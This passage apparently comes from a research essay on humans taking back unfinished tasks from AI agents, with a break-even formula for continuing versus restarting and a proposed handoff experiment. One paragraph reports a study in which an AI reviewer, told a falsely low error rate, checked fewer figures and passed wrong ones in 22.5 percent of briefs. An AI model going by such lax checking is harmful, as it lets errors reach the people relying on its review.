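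A structured note may also help only with the questions it was designed to answer. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, structured notes improved the receiving models' reports of completed actions by ten percentage points, but the models made the right number of updates about as often as before (95.3 percent, compared with 95.5 percent).

The best format probably depends on the decision, but nobody can yet say which format suits which decision. The prediction would be wrong if one format gave the best results for checking, continuing and deciding whether to start over.

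### Time pressure matters only where the task keeps moving

The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* cautions against applying all of Bainbridge's advice to AI in offices, because plant operators may have only seconds to prevent an accident. If a task can wait, a slow takeover should waste working time without making the result worse.

The evidence for moving tasks, such as driving, is strong, but it is doubtful that the effect is limited to them. People can be short of time even when the task itself isn't changing. For example, a user with a report due at five o'clock may skip the checks at half past four.

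A fair test would give some people a tight deadline and others plenty of time, on one task that changes and one that doesn't. The prediction would be wrong if the deadline caused as many additional errors in the unchanging task as in the changing one, which is quite possible. It is safer to predict only that, without a deadline, a ten-minute delay before the first action should not harm a task that doesn't change.

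### When continuing saves time

A user who gets a task back must decide whether to continue the agent's work or start again. The following numbers are invented to illustrate that choice. Suppose the whole task takes *T* = 120 minutes by hand. Rebuilding the picture takes *R* = 20 minutes, and checking the agent's part takes *V* = 15. The remaining work goes *k* = 1.2 times slower than usual because the user has to fit it to somebody else's approach. If the agent has finished a fraction *f* of the task, continuing saves time only if

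*R* + *V* + *k*(1 − *f*)*T* < *T*

With these numbers, the agent saves the user time only if 35 + 144(1 − *f*) is less than 120, which means the finished fraction *f* must exceed about 0.41. A task returned half finished takes the user 107 minutes, 13 fewer than doing it all by hand. A task returned a quarter finished takes 143 minutes, which is 23 more.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

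| Change to the example | Fraction the agent must have finished |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.41 |
| The user watched the agent and needs no time to catch up (*R* = 0) | 0.27 |
| The remaining work goes at normal speed (*k* = 1) | 0.29 |
| The user skips the checks (*V* = 0) | 0.31 |
| Catching up takes twice as long (*R* = 40) | 0.55 |
| The whole task takes 240 minutes | 0.29 |
| The whole task takes 30 minutes | Continuing never saves time |

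*R* and *V* probably grow with the size of the task and with the agent's share of it, so the advantage of long tasks is smaller than it looks here. The sum also leaves out the time spent instructing the agent. If that took ten minutes, the agent would have saved time overall only when *f* exceeded 0.48.

Users also can't see *f* when they open the task. A user might spend the 35 minutes on catching up and checking, and only then find that the agent has done a quarter of the work. Finishing it takes another 108 minutes, while starting again takes 120, so she should continue even though she has already spent more time on the handoff than it can save her. After those 35 minutes, starting again is faster only if *f* is below about 0.17. An honest estimate of progress at the top of the handoff note would let the user decide before spending that time.

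Her own estimates may also be off. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of people who temporarily stopped using language models at work, participants often underestimated how long tasks would take without the models. Someone who thought the 120-minute task took 90 minutes would put the threshold at 0.49 and start again too often.

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, includes a similar calculation. It adds the model's working time, an expert's review time and, whenever the model's result isn't good enough, the full time a person needs to do the task. A failed attempt therefore saves no time in that calculation, whereas the one above counts both the time saved by usable parts and the time needed to understand them.

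Skipping the checks lowers the threshold but may not save time overall. Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that a claim about time saved means little without the number of errors that get through. He proposes dividing the minutes saved per task by the additional errors per task. If skipping the 15-minute check lets through five more errors in every hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if the average error takes less than 15 ÷ 0.05, or 300 minutes, to fix.

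Lijo also tested this with an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each of a set of business briefs. When he told it that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5 percent of briefs. When he told it the true rate, it passed no wrong figures. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave, but a user who overestimates an agent has the same reason to check less.

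### What a second return does to the threshold

The user may solve the problem that stopped the agent, give the task back to it, and later receive it unfinished again. If the second return also adds 35 minutes, the condition becomes 70 + 144(1 − *f*) < 120, where *f* is the total share of the task the agent has done. The threshold rises from 0.41 to 0.65. Later returns may take less time because the user remembers part of the work, so the table also includes the case where each one adds half as much time as the first.

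| Number of returns | Threshold if each costs 35 minutes | Threshold if later ones cost 17.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 4 | Continuing never saves time | 0.77 |

Zhou and colleagues found that intermediate checks, which caught errors before the agent built on them, save time. The table seems to contradict this finding because it assumes that the additional returns achieve nothing. A return saves time on average if the chance of catching an error, multiplied by the time the error would waste, exceeds the time the return takes. For an error that would waste 60 minutes, a 35-minute return needs a 58 percent chance of catching it to break even, and a five-minute check needs only 8 percent. Frequent returns are therefore worthwhile when each one is brief and comes at a point where the agent is likely to have gone wrong.

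### An experiment with people

Bishop and colleagues tested the content of handover reports but not how well a recipient could work with them. To measure this, an experimenter could recruit programmers who can fix a certain kind of software fault unaided, and first time each of them fixing one. The participants would then do other work while an agent appeared to repair a second, similar fault. The experimenter would have recorded the agent's runs in advance, so that everyone who took over the task at a given stage received identical files.

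The main design would have six groups, with participants getting the task back when it was 25, 50 or 75 percent complete, either with or without notice. Ganz and colleagues chose their switch points by the number of steps the first model usually took, but an agent can use half its steps on a tenth of the work. It would be better to measure completion by how long other programmers who know the task and the files take to finish each version.

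In the notice condition, one message would appear two minutes before the return, and a second would announce the return and give the reason. In the other condition, the agent would stop with no message. Neither message should mention errors. The notice in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* told the receiving agents that the earlier steps contained serious errors, which gives a recipient a reason to search as well as a warning.

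Three comparison groups would show where any cost comes from.

| Who did the first half | Break before the second half | What the group helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | None | Normal performance on the second half |
| The participant | As long as the agent's run | The cost of being away |
| Another programmer | As long as the agent's run | The additional cost of not having done the work |

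If people finished an agent's work just as well as they finished another programmer's, the difficulty would come from inheriting unfinished work rather than from automation.

The experimenter would record when participants opened the task, when they first changed something, which early changes they later reversed and how long they took in total. Before the first change, the experimenter would pause the task and briefly ask participants what the agent had finished, what it had not tested and what was likely to fail next. Each version would contain one hidden error and one restriction that the agent had discovered, such as a file that must not change. Afterwards, reviewers who didn't know which group each participant was in would look for remaining faults.

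The experiment would need about 64 people with notice and 64 without, or 21 to 22 in each of the six groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of notice (half a standard deviation). It would need many more people to test whether notice matters more at some stages than at others. The main result should come from each person's first return, because practice would probably make later returns easier, as it did for drivers.

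The remaining predictions need variations on this design. To test the effect of who decides, some participants would make the agent's main design choices during the run. Each would be paired with someone who received the same files without having made any choices, so the two would differ only in their involvement. Other groups could receive the work once or three times. Others could get a full record, a structured note or a diagram before checking the work, continuing it or deciding whether to start over. To test time pressure, the experiment could have the program either stay as it was or keep processing customers' orders during the repair, and give half the participants in each case a tight deadline.

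The same data would replace the invented numbers in the break-even example. Reading and checking overlap too much to measure *R* and *V* separately, but the example uses only their sum, which screen recordings could provide. Researchers could estimate *k* by comparing the time participants then spend on the remaining work with the time the other programmers needed.
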